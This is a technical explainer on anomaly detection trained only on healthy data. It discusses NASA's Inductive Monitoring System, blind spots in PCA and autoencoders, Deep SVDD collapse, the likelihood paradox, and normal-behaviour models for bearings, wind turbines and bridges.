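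Iverson (2005), in *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*, re-examined the launch data with the Inductive Monitoring System, a NASA program that learns only from healthy operation. The program treats each set of simultaneous readings as a point and covers the healthy points with boxes. During training, it stretches the nearest box to include each new point if the point is close enough, and otherwise starts a new box. A smaller limit on this distance produces more and smaller boxes, which describe normal operation more tightly. During monitoring, the anomaly score grows with a new point's distance from the nearest box.

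Iverson trained one model for each wing on ten earlier Columbia flights, using four temperature sensors per wing. Because the outside temperature differed from flight to flight, Iverson expressed three of the readings relative to the fourth, which came from a sensor at the landing gear. This removed much of the weather's effect, so the boxes could be narrower. The left-wing model had 1,212 boxes and the right-wing model had 840.

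Both wings scored low until shortly after the foam struck. The left wing's score then climbed well past the caution level of 20, to nearly three times the right wing's score, which stayed well below that level. The left wing's score rose even though the ten training flights included no labeled example of a breached wing. The right wing's low score makes the result more convincing, because both wings went through the same launch and a general change in flight conditions would probably have raised both scores.

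This evidence comes from one flight, analysed after investigators had found the cause, and Iverson looked at the wings because the damage was there. The caution level was also so low that, by Iverson's estimate, about 4% of healthy readings would exceed it. At four readings a second, that is roughly ten a minute, so controllers could have learned much only from a lasting rise. Even then, they would have known only that the wing's temperatures no longer fitted the earlier flights, and would have had to find out why.

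NASA went on to use the program in operations. According to NASA's *Information Technology*, it searched data from wing-impact sensors on three later shuttle flights, confirmed the analysts' findings and flagged more points, which they then investigated. NASA's *AMISS Certified for ISS* describes a version for the International Space Station as the first data-driven monitoring of this kind in the station's mission control. Controllers asked for an extension after the software found, in archived data from a rate-gyro unit, signs of wear several months before the unit came out of service.

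### Unusual readings that are harmless

A minimum-volume set separates common readings from rare ones, but a rare reading isn't necessarily dangerous. The definition guarantees some false alarms. With α at 0.27% and one reading an hour, a healthy bearing will produce about 24 readings a year outside its range. Ruff and colleagues call such a reading an outlier, a rare case from the normal process, and compare it to a rare breed of cat. The model can also miss a dangerous condition that is common. If a pump has always run with damaging vibration, the model classifies that vibration as normal.

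Catching unknown faults depends largely on choosing what to monitor. Friction in a failing bearing produces heat, so an unexplained rise in the bearing's temperature is physical evidence of trouble, unlike an unusual reading from an unrelated sensor. But an alarm doesn't always mean a fault. Half of the twenty windows that the nuclear plant's fan models flagged had no known cause. An alarm is best treated as a reason for someone to inspect the machine and diagnose any problem.

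### The smallest region depends on the scale

Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every length by the same factor, so the smallest region still covers the same readings. A nonlinear change of scale, such as taking logarithms, can change which readings it covers. Suppose a healthy machine vibrates at around 1 mm/s with occasional higher values, and the natural logarithm of its vibration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shortest range that holds 95% of the readings is 0.26 to 2.32 mm/s if length is measured in mm/s, but 0.38 to 2.66 mm/s if it is measured on a logarithmic scale such as decibels. A reading of 2.5 mm/s is therefore an anomaly on the first scale and normal on the second, even though the data and α are the same.

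Rescaling the data can make the problem much worse. If the engineer replaces each temperature with its percentile among healthy readings, the healthy values spread evenly from 0 to 100. A region that rejects the readings closest to 70 °C is then just as small as one that rejects the extremes. Nobody would choose that scale on purpose, but a neural network learns its own internal features, and Ruff and colleagues note that these can leave blind spots for some inputs.

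The engineer can avoid this problem by stating what they assume about faults. Steinwart and colleagues stress that the assumed spread of anomalies, along with the density level, helps define what counts as anomalous. Once the engineer has fixed that spread in physical terms, the units no longer matter, because a change of scale multiplies the healthy density and the fault density by the same factor at each point and leaves the ratio used in the test unchanged. In the vibration example, the engineer has to decide whether faults are more evenly spread in mm/s or in decibels. Decibels would suit faults that multiply the vibration. The choice matters mainly near the edge of the normal range, since a reading of 20 mm/s lies far outside that range on either scale.

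Methods that add up unscaled distances across several sensors are sensitive to the choice of units. If the shaft speed normally varies by 20 revolutions per minute, a fault that raises the bearing temperature by 6 °C hardly changes the total distance. Iverson recommends expressing each reading as a percentage of its expected range, or giving more weight to the readings that matter most.

### Faults hidden in the training data

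The whole argument assumes that the training records are healthy. Ruff and colleagues mention machines that had already begun to degrade, unnoticed, while their data were being collected. They describe such records as a mixture,

P = (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻

where P⁺ is healthy operation, P⁻ is faulty operation and η is the share of faulty readings.

Suppose the bearing was already failing, and running at 76 °C, in 1% of its full-load records. A limit set three standard deviations above the average would rise from 73 °C to 73.6 °C and still catch the fault. If 10% of the records were faulty, the limit would rise to 76.8 °C and the model would miss most readings from the failing bearing.

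A more exact method, the minimum-volume set, handles the 1% of faulty readings worse. It may leave out only 0.27% of the training readings, so it has to include some of the faulty ones. The smallest addition that does this is a separate interval from about 74.7 to 77.3 °C. The flexibility that let the set fit two healthy loads therefore also causes faulty readings in that interval to be classed as normal.

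Raising α is a partial remedy. At 2%, the set can leave out all the faulty readings, and the accepted range shrinks to 67.4 to 72.6 °C. However, about 1% of healthy readings now cause alarms, nearly four times as many as before. When Hinkamp and colleagues suspect contamination, they similarly remove the most extreme values before recording each neuron's range. Both remedies rely on faulty readings being rarer than the share the engineer discards. If a bearing ran with the same defect for half of the training period, the faulty readings are too common to remove this way, and only a maintenance log or an inspection can reveal the defect.

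## When the model accepts faults as normal

A model trained only on fault-free records can still reconstruct faulty readings, because training does not penalise it for doing so. Several common designs reconstruct readings that no healthy machine would produce, so the anomaly score can stay low while the machine fails.

### Readings that PCA rebuilds perfectly

Suppose two pressure gauges on the same pipe always agree and read close to 1 bar in healthy operation. The healthy records lie on the line (x, x), near the point (1, 1). PCA keeps only the direction of this line and replaces each new pair of readings with the nearest point on it. If the gauges read 1.1 and 0.9, the nearest point is (1, 1) and the anomaly score is 0.01. If both read 100 bar, the pair is already on the line, so the model rebuilds it exactly and the score is zero.

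Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that the same can happen with any number of sensors, building on work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988. As before, μ is the healthy average and the columns of V are the directions PCA keeps. Take any reading of the form a = μ + Vc, where c is any list of numbers. The columns of V have length one and are at right angles to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the rebuilt reading is

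â = VVᵀ(a − μ) + μ = V(VᵀV)c + μ = Vc + μ = a

The residual is zero for every c. Moving outwards from the edge of the healthy data increases the distance from all healthy readings at once, so PCA perfectly rebuilds some readings that are arbitrarily far from the data. The proof also covers autoencoders with only linear layers, since they learn the same subspace as PCA.

A PCA monitor that uses only the residual therefore accepts an infinitely large region, the opposite of a minimum-volume set. A fixed limit on each gauge would catch 100 bar, but subtler faults can also lie along the directions that PCA keeps, which are those in which healthy data vary most. For example, healthy bearings may all warm together as the load rises. They may also warm together if a shared oil cooler fails. The model could then reconstruct their temperatures well while each is still below its own limit, so both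 checks could miss the fault.

### Neural networks with similar gaps

A nonlinear autoencoder could in principle reconstruct only inputs within the range of the healthy data, but training does not make it do so. A ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line outside its training data, so it may reconstruct every input along that line, including faulty ones.

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders, which compressed two readings into one number, on artificial data. With a single group of 100 healthy points, the ReLU network rebuilt some readings well outside the group almost perfectly, and better than many readings within the healthy area. With two groups, it also rebuilt readings in the gap between them. In networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very high or low inputs, the area of low error closely matched a single group, but with two groups it also included a band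 in the gap. A model monitoring a machine that runs at two loads could therefore miss faults that put readings between the two healthy groups.

They then trained a larger network on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image into two numbers. Decoding a pair of numbers away from those of the training images produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. The network rebuilt this image with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0 and 1 rebuilt a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

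These results show that such inputs exist, but not how often a real fault would resemble one. The researchers searched for the images deliberately and generated them with the network's own decoder. Another low-error region contained slanted 1s, which a user would probably want the network to accept. The effect also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and in some runs a low-error region disappeared after one round of training and reappeared after the next.

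The problem occurred even with a bottleneck of two numbers, which is very few for an image. Engineers also cannot shrink the bottleneck freely. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) notes that an autoencoder may memorise its input if the compressed code is too large, and may lose essential information if it is too small.

If a few faults have slipped into the training records, long training makes the model more likely to accept them as normal. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on images of the digit 0, with 5% images of the digit 2 mixed in as faults. At first the network rebuilt the 0s much better than the 2s, because most of the training images were 0s. Once the errors on the 0s were small, the 2s produced the largest corrections, and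 by the time training had converged the network rebuilt both digits about equally well. Stopping early preserved the difference, but the network was then worse at rebuilding the 0s.

### A range that is too wide or too small

A machine has two motors and runs one at a time, using each equally often and at any power from zero to full. Each reading gives the power of both motors as fractions of full power, so healthy readings have the form (p, 0) or (0, q). Then a relay sticks and both motors run at half power, which gives the reading (0.5, 0.5).

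The first PCA direction explains 80% of the variance in the healthy readings, so an engineer who follows the common rule of explaining 95% of the variance keeps both directions. The model then rebuilds every possible pair of readings exactly, so it misses the fault. If the engineer keeps only one direction, the fault scores 0.0625, but so does a healthy machine with one motor at full power. Any threshold low enough to catch the fault also causes false alarms.

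Yamaç and colleagues describe these two failures in general terms. The healthy data have several components, here one for each motor, and the model should be able to produce only those components. A linear model cannot do this because its outputs form a flat space through the origin, so if they include two components, they also include every sum of the two. The researchers call the resulting missed faults "join blindness", after the join, which is the smallest flat space that contains all the components.

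A model with too little capacity fails in the opposite way. It tends to keep the directions of variation that all the components share and drop those specific to one component, so it reconstructs some healthy readings badly. For a linear model with M equally common components, and under some simplifying assumptions, this happens when the variance in each shared direction is more than 1/M of the variance in each specific direction. With ten components, a specific direction therefore needs more than ten times the variance of a shared one to be kept first.

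The researchers tested three small networks on artificial data with two healthy components and anomalies close to the plane that contains both.

| Network | Average error on healthy test data | Average error on anomalies | How often a random anomaly scores higher than a random healthy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code (range too wide) | 0.143 | 0.136 | 46% |
| ReLU, two-number code | 0.244 | 1.624 | 100% |
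| Linear, one-number code (range too small) | 1.386 | 1.435 | 42% |

An uninformative score would give 50% in the last column. The ReLU network succeeded because it could bend its range to follow the two components. Nonlinearity makes this possible but does not guarantee it, as the networks of Bouman and Heskes show.

Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the healthy digits and the other handwritten digits as anomalies, so nobody had constructed the test images to fool the network. They set the threshold from healthy images. Even with the extra training described below, the model's reconstruction error flagged 88% of the 8s but only 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. The researchers attribute the missed 1s to their position between the healthy digits, in the part of the range that should be empty. The 9s are probably too close to healthy digits when compared pixel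 by pixel.

### A second score for distance along the kept directions

The residual measures how far a reading lies from the subspace that PCA keeps. Engineers have long added a second score, Hotelling's T², for how far the reading has moved within that subspace:

T² = Σ tⱼ² / λⱼ

Here tⱼ is the reading's distance from the healthy average along direction j, and λⱼ is the variance of the healthy data in that direction. The squared prediction error, or SPE, is the sum of the squared residuals. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) uses the usual joint rule, under which the plant is considered fault-free only if both scores are below their thresholds.

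This solves the problem with the two gauges. If their healthy readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, a reading of 100 bar on both is 1,980 standard deviations from the average, and T² is about 3.9 million, compared with a threshold of about 6.6 for a false alarm rate of 1%. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) explains that this threshold, which comes from the chi-squared distribution, relies on the healthy data following a normal distribution.

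T² does not help with the two motors. With both directions kept, T² is 3 for the fault and 6 for a healthy machine with one motor at full power. T² measures distance from the overall average, and the fault lies closer to that average than many healthy readings do. T² can detect readings far outside the data but not readings in a gap between healthy groups.

T² also rises when a healthy plant moves to a load it has rarely run at, because the kept directions largely reflect ordinary changes in operation. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), on heating and ventilation systems, states that for this reason SPE usually detects the faults. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) still recommends using both scores, because they capture different kinds of change. Using both causes more false alarms unless the engineer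 raises the thresholds, since two tests with a 1% false alarm rate each can together produce a rate of up to 2%.

An autoencoder can have a similar second score, based on how unusual its compressed code is. Beggel and colleagues trained a network on images of T-shirts and tested it with pullovers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies detected and the share of normal images accepted, was 0.72 with the reconstruction error alone, 0.73 with the code alone and 0.80 with both. Bouman and Heskes warn that the code score is also unreliable, because an encoder maps many different inputs to the same code, so an anomaly's code can be close to those of healthy data.

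### Stored healthy patterns and artificial faults

Another remedy restricts what the decoder can produce. A memory-based autoencoder stores a limited set of codes from healthy data and rebuilds every input from those codes. The reconstruction of a faulty input should then look healthy, leaving a large residual.

The memory can also prevent the network from rebuilding healthy inputs well. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* that this depends on the memory's size, and Bouman and Heskes describe the loss as severe. A small memory may leave out a rare but healthy operating state, while a large one lets the decoder combine more patterns and rebuild more faults. The measured benefit also varies. Astrid and colleagues compared models on photographs of ten kinds of object, treating one kind as normal. A memory model ranked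 a random anomaly above a random normal image 60.9% of the time, and a plain autoencoder did so 60.1% of the time.

Training with artificial anomalies penalizes the network for reproducing faults, which training on healthy data alone does not do. The engineer alters healthy examples and trains the network to return the original instead of the altered version. Choosing the alterations is difficult. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls it a severe drawback that the artificial anomalies must match the real ones, which are unknown. For surveillance video, for example, researchers have skipped frames to imitate fast movement, but this does little to prepare a network to detect an unattended fire.

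Astrid and colleagues use a second network to generate the alterations. It is trained to add as much noise as possible to a healthy example while the autoencoder can still rebuild the result, which helps expose gaps like those Bouman and Heskes found. The autoencoder then trains on these examples, and the two networks take turns. This raised the result on the photographs from 60.1% to 67.8%, while ordinary random noise reached 63.2% at best. They also had to choose how strongly to reward large alterations. Strong alterations worked best on the photographs but could do harm on video and network-traffic data, and an engineer without recorded faults cannot easily tell whether they will help.

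Yamaç and colleagues use alterations of a set kind and require the output to be close to the clean example and at least a minimum distance from the altered one, proportional to the size of the alteration. If training meets this requirement, the altered example is certain to have a large reconstruction error. The guarantee applies only to alterations that occurred in training, so the model may still miss faults that resemble none of them.

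They trained the method on clean photographs and artificial alterations such as blur and noise, then tested it on photographs with blur, noise, rain or underwater haze. Averaged over 16 tests, the new method ranked a damaged photograph above a clean one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for a plain autoencoder, which is no better than chance. The new method did well on rain and haze, which were absent from training, but the clean photographs in those tests came from a different, sharper collection, which may have made the task easier. The plain autoencoder did better on the mildest blur, with 73% against 61%.

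The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, to remove more of the unwanted range. In the digit experiment, adding a score from this second network raised the share of 1s detected from 12% to 60%, but 87% of the 9s still went undetected.

### Distance to a centre, and how it collapses

Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not rebuild its input at all. A network φ maps each reading to a point in a learned space, and training pulls the healthy points towards a centre c. The anomaly score is the squared distance from c. As *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) sets out, a common version minimises

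(1/N) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

where N is the number of healthy examples and the second term keeps the network's weights Wₗ small. A network can make the first term zero by mapping every possible input to c. If it can do this with all its weights at zero, the second term vanishes as well, and the result is a perfect solution to the training problem. Every fault then also scores zero.

The original remedy was to restrict the network so it could not easily produce this constant. *One-Class Classification* (2021) lists the restrictions: the centre must stay fixed during training, the network must have no bias terms, and its units should be unbounded. A bias term is a constant that a layer adds to its output, so a network with zero weights could use one to output c. A bounded unit at its limit also produces a constant.

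Later work tried to remove these restrictions. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes adding noise in training or giving the network an extra classification task. *DASVDD* (2021) also makes the network rebuild its input, which rules out a constant output, but the two goals are hard to balance and training can end up improving only one of them. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as a weakness of Deep SVDD.

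Complete collapse is easy to notice because all scores become equal, but a partial loss of information is harder to spot. The training loss falls whenever the network discards a quantity that varies among healthy readings, even if that quantity would reveal a fault.

### Density models that rate foreign images as more likely

A model that estimates probability density should be less prone to these problems. Total probability must equal one, so the model cannot assign a high density everywhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) applies this idea to autoencoders, whose reconstruction error ideally rises as the density of the training data falls.

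Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density models can fail too. They trained Glow, a model that computes an image's density exactly, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned the house numbers a much higher density than the images it was trained on. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density, it scored 2.39 on the house numbers, 3.39 on the training images and 3.46 on new images of animals and vehicles.

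The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which scored 2.96 on new clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits. Two other types of density model also showed the reversal, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the pictures of animals and vehicles as more likely than new house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to the foreign images, which varied less than the training images and so fell in a region of high density.

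One explanation is that a point can have high density even though data rarely fall near it. Suppose a plant has 100 independent sensors, each with a normal distribution, and a logging error replaces every reading with that sensor's long-run average. This set of averages has the highest possible density, about e⁵⁰ times that of a typical healthy set of readings. Healthy sets almost never come close to it, because some of the 100 sensors are nearly always well above or below average. A monitor that raises an alarm only at low density would miss the error, even with a perfect model. A monitor that also raises an alarm at unusually high density would catch it, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that a test of this type can outperform density alone.

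*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) gives a related account. Simple images can vary in only a few ways, so the model may assign them a high density within a region so thin that it holds almost no probability. This would explain why a model never generates the foreign images to which it assigns such high density. The paper's method therefore also estimates how many directions the data can vary in around an input, and it clearly outperformed density alone.

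These accounts do not explain why trained networks favour simple images so consistently. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) found the same preference after retraining models on only the 10% of images with the lowest density, and even on a single such image. The paper calls the cause an open problem. Reconstruction can have a similar bias. When Yamaç and colleagues tested a large pretrained image autoencoder, its error on strongly blurred photographs was about a ninth of its error on sharp ones, probably because blurred photographs have less detail to reconstruct.

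Plants that monitor a few dozen temperatures and pressures may be less affected, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) finds that the reversal is rare in tabular data. Camera images and detailed vibration spectra are more like the data in which it occurs. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that it is strongest when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones. A fault that makes a signal simpler, such as a sensor that stops responding, is therefore worth checking for separately.

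### Why healthy test data cannot reveal the failure

Engineers normally test a model on data they held back from training. If those data are all healthy, the test shows how often the monitor raises false alarms but not how often it misses faults. Two models can score every healthy reading identically and still score faults completely differently, so no statistic calculated from the healthy readings can distinguish them.

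Choosing the model with the lowest error on healthy data can mean choosing the worse monitor. In the artificial-data test by Yamaç and colleagues, the linear network with the overly wide range had a lower error on healthy data than the ReLU network (0.143 against 0.244) but detected anomalies no better than chance. In their photograph tests, the method that detected damage far better than the plain autoencoder typically had more than ten times its squared error on clean images.

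Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for the failure by generating inputs from the network's code space and looking for ones that the network rebuilds well but that are clearly not healthy. They could do this on a simple grid for a two-number code, and they suggest an optimisation method for larger codes. A search that finds no such inputs does not prove that none exist. Since the low-error regions in their experiments appeared and disappeared during training, an engineer would have to repeat the search whenever the model is retrained.

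Recorded or simulated faults provide a more direct test, but only for faults of the same kinds. Published results often depend on such examples. In their standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues trained only on normal data but used a validation set that included anomalies to choose which version of each network to keep. A plant with no recorded faults could not choose a version this way, so its monitor may perform worse than the benchmarks suggest.

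## Covering more operating conditions without accepting faults

The pooled bearing model missed the fault because it used a single temperature range for every load and season. Most of that range came from changes in load and weather, which plants usually measure. An engineer can accept a wide range of loads and weather, use these measurements to calculate the temperature a healthy bearing should have, and set a narrow limit on how far the measured temperature can differ from it.

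### The bearing at every load

A third engineer takes the same records as the pooled model and fits an equation m(z), which predicts the bearing's temperature from the load and the weather, z. The monitor then judges only the residual,

r = x − m(z)

where x is the measured temperature. Suppose the healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 1.2 °C, a little more than the 1 °C spread at full load because the fitted equation is not perfect. The three-standard-deviation rule now accepts any reading within 3.6 °C of the expected one.

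At full load the model predicts 70 °C, so the faulty bearing at 76 °C is five standard deviations too hot and triggers an alarm. At part load it predicts 55 °C, so the healthy bearing at 55 °C does not trigger an alarm. The same fault at part load heats the bearing to 61 °C, again 6 °C above the prediction. The pooled model would score that reading as almost perfectly normal because it is only 1 °C from the yearly average.

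| | Narrow model | Pooled model | Model using load and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty bearing at full load, 76 °C | Alarm | Missed fault | Alarm |
| Healthy bearing at part load, 55 °C | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Faulty bearing at part load, 61 °C | Alarm, but healthy readings there also raise one | Missed fault | Alarm |
| Share of the 0 to 120 °C scale accepted at any one moment | 5% | 30% | 6% |

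The gain depends on how much of the healthy variation the operating variables explain. For a well-fitted model, the variance of the readings splits into two parts:

Var(x) = Var(m(z)) + Var(r)

Here the pooled variance is 6² = 36, and the residual variance is 1.2² = 1.44, so load and weather account for 96% of the total. If they accounted for only half, the residual's standard deviation would be 4.2 °C and the monitor would miss the 6 °C fault.

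This design does not extend the training range. At a load outside the records, m(z) is an extrapolation and can be as wrong as the pump models were at 60% flow.

### Choosing inputs for a wind turbine

Wind turbines suit this approach because their load changes constantly and they record most of the causes. *Generalizable Temperature Nowcasting with Physics-Constrained RNNs for Predictive Maintenance* (2024) describes wind speed as the main driver of bearing temperatures. It also points out that a monitor does not have to forecast the wind. The monitor only needs the bearing's expected temperature now, which it can calculate from the current rotor speed.

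A model usually needs more than one input. *The Impact of Feature Causality on Normal Behaviour Models* (Felgueira, 2019) studied 16 turbines with nine gearbox-bearing failures in 2012 and 2013. The rotor's speed levelled off at about 16 revolutions per minute while its power kept rising, so a model needs both as inputs. Models that leave out the outside temperature raise many more alarms in summer.

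Adding inputs can also ruin the monitor. When a gearbox bearing overheats, it warms the surrounding oil, and a model that predicts the bearing's temperature from the oil's will then expect a hotter bearing. Suppose a fault heats the bearing by δ and the oil by γ, and the model raises its expectation by b degrees for each degree of oil temperature. The fault then changes the residual by only

δ − bγ

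If the bearing warms by 6 °C, the oil warms by 5 °C and b is 1, the residual rises by 1 °C. The monitor would miss this fault even if the oil temperature made the model twice as accurate on healthy data and so narrowed the limit to 1.8 °C.

Felgueira found this problem in the turbine data. Adding the gearbox oil temperature made the predictions for healthy turbines more accurate, but using inputs affected by the bearing's heat "completely eliminated" the ability to detect faults. Choosing inputs by their accuracy on healthy data would therefore have led to the wrong ones. Felgueira instead sorts inputs by cause and effect. Wind speed, outside temperature, rotor speed, power and blade angle affect the bearing's temperature without depending on it, whereas heat flows both ways between the bearing and the oil. Sorting them this way requires knowledge of the machine, because a correlation doesn't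 show which variable affects the other.

A fault can change even a variable that normally describes the load. A pump with a worn impeller moves less water and draws less power. A model that predicts power from the measured flow may miss the wear, because the power fits the reduced flow. If the engineer uses the commanded pump speed instead, the predicted power stays at its original level and the wear shows up in the residual.

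Past values of the monitored variable are harder to judge as inputs because they can hide a fault. If a model gives a weight of 0.9 to the bearing's previous temperature, a lasting 6 °C rise leaves a residual of only 0.6 °C once the previous reading includes the rise. Yet Felgueira found that models with past temperatures did best overall. They handled stops and other unusual operation better, which reduces false alarms, and an abnormal rate of warming can still produce a residual. Averaging the residuals over six hours also removed much of the noise, so a small but lasting rise before a failure became visible. The study covered only nine failures on one wind farm, so this ranking may not hold for other faults.

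A broken sensor among the inputs causes a different problem. If the bearing's load sensor sticks at the part-load value, the model predicts 55 °C while the healthy bearing runs at 70 °C, and the monitor raises a false alarm. Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen, in *Sensor-Error-Robust Normal Behavior Modeling for Wind Turbine Failure Prediction*, warn that one distorted input can spread errors throughout a model and make months of its predictions unusable. They use about 1,000 turbine-years of data from 136 offshore turbines, and train on a full year so that the data include every season. Their autoencoder receives the sensor readings and a list of which ones to ignore. They hide some readings during training, so staff can later have the model ignore a faulty sensor without replacing the model.

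### Bridges under changing temperature

Bridge monitors often track natural frequencies, the rates at which a structure vibrates most readily. Damage can change these frequencies, but so can the weather. Temperature and traffic can mask damage or mimic it, according to *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (2026). On KW51, a steel railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium, one frequency rises clearly in cold weather. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) attributes this rise to frost in the ballast, the layer of stones under the track.

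In *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances*, Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026) tested corrections for weather on a 50-metre concrete bridge near Hamburg. They trained models on seven months of readings from six strain sensors, using two temperatures and humidity as operating variables. To imitate a change in the structure, engineers then placed sandbags at the centre of the bridge, increasing the weight in steps from 680 to 2,160 kg.

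Two of the models differed in how they combined the weather variables. The simpler, additive model gave each variable its own curve and added up the effects, while the other also let the effect of one variable depend on another. In the three weeks between training and the first sandbag, the additive model raised 13 false alarms and the more flexible model raised 65. Each model had a threshold that 0.1% of the training readings exceeded. At that rate, each would have raised about three alarms in those three weeks. The additive model also flagged more readings after the weights were added.

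Neumann and colleagues suspect that those three weeks brought combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in training. An additive model can cope better with new combinations. Suppose the bearing's records cover part load in winter and summer, but full load only in winter. If full load adds 12 °C in winter and summer adds 5 °C at part load, an additive model predicts a rise of 17 °C for full load in summer. That is correct if the two effects add up, but if cooling works less well on hot days, the true rise is larger and the model raises a false alarm.

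Operating variables can also change how much healthy readings scatter. On KW51, the frequencies vary far more in cold weather, so a monitor that corrects only their expected values still raises many false alarms in frost. If the bearing's residual had a standard deviation of 3 °C in hard frost, almost a quarter of the healthy readings then would fall outside a fixed limit of 3.6 °C. Neumann and colleagues therefore let both the expected values and the expected spread depend on the weather. Their anomaly score is

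d² = (x − m(z))ᵀ Σ(z)⁻¹ (x − m(z))

where Σ(z) holds the variances and covariances of healthy readings in conditions z. With one sensor, d is the residual divided by the standard deviation expected in that weather.

On KW51, this score largely removed the clusters of false alarms in cold weather and still detected a 2019 refit of the bridge, which served as a stand-in for damage. But the wider limits in frost reduce sensitivity. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, the bearing's 6 °C fault is only two standard deviations from normal, so a limit of three standard deviations misses it. Only more informative inputs can prevent this loss, because healthy readings are less predictable in those conditions.

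Estimating how the spread changes takes more data than estimating an average. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, notes that records below freezing are sparse on KW51, where the changes are greatest. In the paper's simulations, adding two irrelevant operating variables increased the error of a kernel method, because fewer past readings were close to the current conditions in every variable. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was less accurate overall, but the extra variables hardly affected it.

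If nobody has measured the weather, engineers can use PCA to remove the directions in which the readings vary most, assuming that these reflect the environment. They have to guess how many to remove. Removing too few leaves some of the weather's effect in the score, and removing too many can discard the signs of damage.

### A separate model for each operating mode

Some machines switch between distinct modes, such as start-up, steady production and cleaning, that a smooth curve describes poorly. An engineer can train one model per mode and use the one that matches the machine's current mode. If the bearing ran only at part load and full load, the two models would have narrow normal ranges around 55 °C and 70 °C, each valid only at its own load.

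Natsumeda, Mizoguchi and colleagues compared separate models with broader ones in *Unsupervised anomaly detection under a multiple modeling strategy via model set optimization*. Their five datasets came from a satellite, a Mars rover, computer servers, people exercising and a simulated chemical plant. They trained one network on all the data, then adapted copies of it to groups of neighbouring modes or sensors. They chose the groups to minimise the models' errors on healthy data plus a penalty for each extra model.

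The table gives averages over the five datasets. Precision is the share of flagged readings that were anomalous, recall is the share of anomalous readings that the monitor flagged, and F1 combines the two into a score with a maximum of 1.

| Strategy | Number of models | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for each mode and sensor group | 35.4 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| One model for everything | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
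| Models for chosen groups | 5.2 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The separate models found most anomalies but raised many false alarms, which Natsumeda and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training data in minor modes. The single model rarely raised a false alarm but missed a third of the anomalous readings. Grouping similar modes gave each model more data without making it fit very different behaviour.

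Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the simulated chemical plant, the single model and the grouped models both had an F1 of 0.89, while the separate models reached only 0.47. On the Mars rover data, the single model did worst, with 0.52. In three of the datasets, the "modes" were different pieces of equipment or data channels, so those results are weaker evidence about one machine changing its operation. The scoring is also generous, because it counts a whole anomalous period as detected if the monitor flags any part of it.

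Switching between models can also cause false alarms. When the bearing's load rises suddenly, the monitor switches to the full-load model, which predicts 70 °C, but the bearing takes time to warm up from 55 °C. The engineer can treat the warm-up as another mode or add the past few hours of load to the model's inputs. During a plant's start-up, different parts become active at different times, so the number of possible modes can grow quickly.

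The method also depends on correct mode labels. In *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines*, Roelofs, Gück and Faulstich (2024) found that communication problems had caused some downtime to be recorded as normal operation. They also accepted a record as normal only if the turbine was producing power, which removes many such errors.

Even a few wrong labels can make a model accept a fault as normal. Suppose 2% of the records labelled "full load" come from a stopped machine whose bearing is at 20 °C. The average drops only from 70 to 69 °C, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 7 °C. The range within three standard deviations of the average then stretches from 48 to 90 °C, which includes the 76 °C reading caused by a fault.

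A wrong operating-mode label during monitoring can also hide a fault. If a bearing at part load overheats by 15 °C, it reaches 70 °C, the temperature the full-load model predicts. If the machine is labeled as running at full load, the monitor will raise no alarm. The same can happen if software infers the mode from the bearing's temperature, so it is safer to take the mode from the control system or from variables that the fault does not affect.

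### Transferring knowledge to thinly covered conditions

A newly installed turbine may have data from only one summer month and none from winter, while another turbine of the same type may already have a full year of data. Roelofs and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 months of data from one turbine, then adjusted them with one to three months of data from another turbine in the same offshore wind farm. The adjusted models separated normal operation from other operating states about as well as models trained on 12 months of the second turbine's own data, and sometimes slightly better.

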